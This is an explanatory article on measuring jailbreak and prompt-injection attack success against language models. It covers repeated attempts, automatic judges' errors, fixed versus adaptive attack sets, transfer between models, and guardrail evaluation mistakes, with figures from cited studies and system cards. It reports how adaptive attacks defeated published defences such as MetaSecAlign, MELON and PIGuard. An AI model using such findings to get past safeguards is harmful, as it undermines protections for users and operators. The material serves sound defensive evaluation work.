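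Published comparisons don't always use the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. With 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% by repeating unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers very random. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI developers in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how prompt-injection success rose with the number of attempts.

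The attempts also have to differ from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 attempts per request, all using the same prompt on a model with its randomness switched off. This amounts to one attempt repeated, so a curve drawn from it would make almost any defence look resistant to a persistent attacker.

Many attacks come in several variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single variant's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded. As with attacks on images, evaluators can score each request by its most successful variant.

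### Judging success

Measuring an attack's success against a language model requires judging whether the response is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues compared three automatic judges on eight attacks and three models. One judge counts any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Another is a language model that also checks how specific and convincing the response is. For an attack that uses languages with little training data, the measured success rate was 96.0% with the first judge and 2.7% with the second. Many of the responses did not refuse but only translated the request back into English.

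The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Under an attack that rewrites requests, the phrase-matching judge gave success rates of 98% for Vicuna-7B and 100% for Qwen3-8B, while the language-model judge gave 64% and 4%.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem. If the true success rate is a, the judge will on average report

(share of real successes it recognises) · a + (share of failures it miscounts) · (1 − a)

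In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge correctly counts 76% of the successes but also counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. This also happens in practice. For example, judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm.

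### Fixed sets of known attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* criticises the common practice of testing defences on a fixed collection of known attack prompts. These prompts worked on some earlier model when researchers published them. That model is therefore the surrogate, and running the collection on a new defence is a transferred attack. Ranking defences by such a test is like ranking them by one column of a transfer table.

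A low attack success rate may have nothing to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, also ran a fixed set of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5. These attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so their success rate would be close to zero whichever defence was added.

Dziemian and colleagues produced a nearly full transfer table. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. In the live competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 8.5%. On the rerun attacks, its rate was 45%, lower than the 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and the 51% for Nova 1 Premier.

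Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust in both tests, but attacks transferred very unevenly between models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. In the graph results, by contrast, the attack on SVD-GCN hardly harmed any other model. One reason for the difference may be that participants could see what worked on one language model and adapt it for others.

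A model's result depends on whether the fixed set includes attacks found on that model. Attacks in the set had a 2.5% success rate against Opus 4.5, or about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked again, so they made up a third or more of the successes but less than 2% of the set. Without them, Opus 4.5 would have looked even safer.

Anthropic deals with this imbalance by leaving out models that participants had targeted. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 attacks from such competitions, selected because they transferred well. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but the test measures only how well they resist attacks built on other models.

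### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, the reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive search raised it to 96%.

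These results refute the claims made for the individual defences, but they don't rank the defences, and the paper warns that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. It tested each defence with the procedure from that defence's original paper, so the tasks, underlying models and definitions of success differ. For one defence, the result is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

The attacks differed too, because the researchers chose whichever they thought most likely to work on each defence. Against MELON, which runs the model a second time to check for injected instructions, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, it succeeded 71% of the time. The lower rate doesn't make PIGuard the stronger defence, because the search can miss attacks that people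 find. On a selected subset of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers between them succeeded every time.

### Whether rankings survive adaptive tests

Later work has run adaptive attacks on several defences under more uniform conditions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each defence. With Qwen3-4B as the underlying model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against this group. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases per model, selected because they were vulnerable, so differences of a few points between defences mean little.

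In *AutoDojo*, newly generated attacks likewise succeeded against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones. In a few cases they did worse than the fixed attacks, partly because the benchmark requires every new attack to differ from the old ones. Evaluators should therefore keep both sets of results, so that the envelope includes the stronger attack in each case.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against one automated attacker, which learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result may not extend to jailbreaks, because a program can recognise a known secret much more easily than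 harmful advice.

Anthropic's system card includes a ranking that changes when the attacker improves. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. The company later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario and the models' extended reasoning on. Probes are detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions.

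| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 19.47 | 0.09 | 15.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 0.39 | 18.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 2.05 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 2.42 | 34.09 |

Opus 5 drops from second place to last without probes, and Fable 5.1 rises from third to first with them. Counting scenarios instead of attempts almost eliminates the differences, because the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in at least 36 of the 40 scenarios against every model without probes.

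Fable 5.1's figures also depend heavily on a different model. When a filter for cyber misuse triggers, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests under the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8, and none was on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The table therefore ranks complete systems, and the models on their own could rank differently.

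### A guardrail's share of the refusals

A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a request before the model sees it. When a protected system refuses, either the guardrail blocked the request or the model declined it, and published results usually add the two together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This was easy because a guardrail returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, and evaluators can count those messages.

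They tested one text-only guardrail on two models, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

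In the last case, the test code gives the guardrail the benchmark's original request instead of the disguised version the attacker sent. This can't happen in real use, because only the evaluator has the original. The attack success rate was 1% in this case, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read the disguised version.

A stronger attack wouldn't reveal this error, because the evaluator removes the disguise, however good, before the guardrail runs. Unlike slack, the error comes from giving the defence help it wouldn't have in real use. Zhang and colleagues found that other groups' published code uses data formats that make this mistake easy, but they found no published result that it had inflated.

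The guardrail's share of refusals includes requests the model would have refused anyway, so it doesn't measure the guardrail's benefit. Compared with unprotected models, the guardrail lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. For another defence, which rechecks answers when an image is present, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 points to 3, which was not statistically significant.

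The difference between two guardrails can also be hard to see when the model refuses most harmful requests by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared a guardrail that can read images with one that can't, using 100 harmful requests in images. On InternVL3-8B, which refuses most such requests without a guardrail, the system refused all 100 with the image-reading guardrail, which blocked 99 of them, and 91 with the other guardrail, which blocked none. On Pixtral-12B, which usually complies, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with the image-reading guardrail and about 60% with text-only ones.
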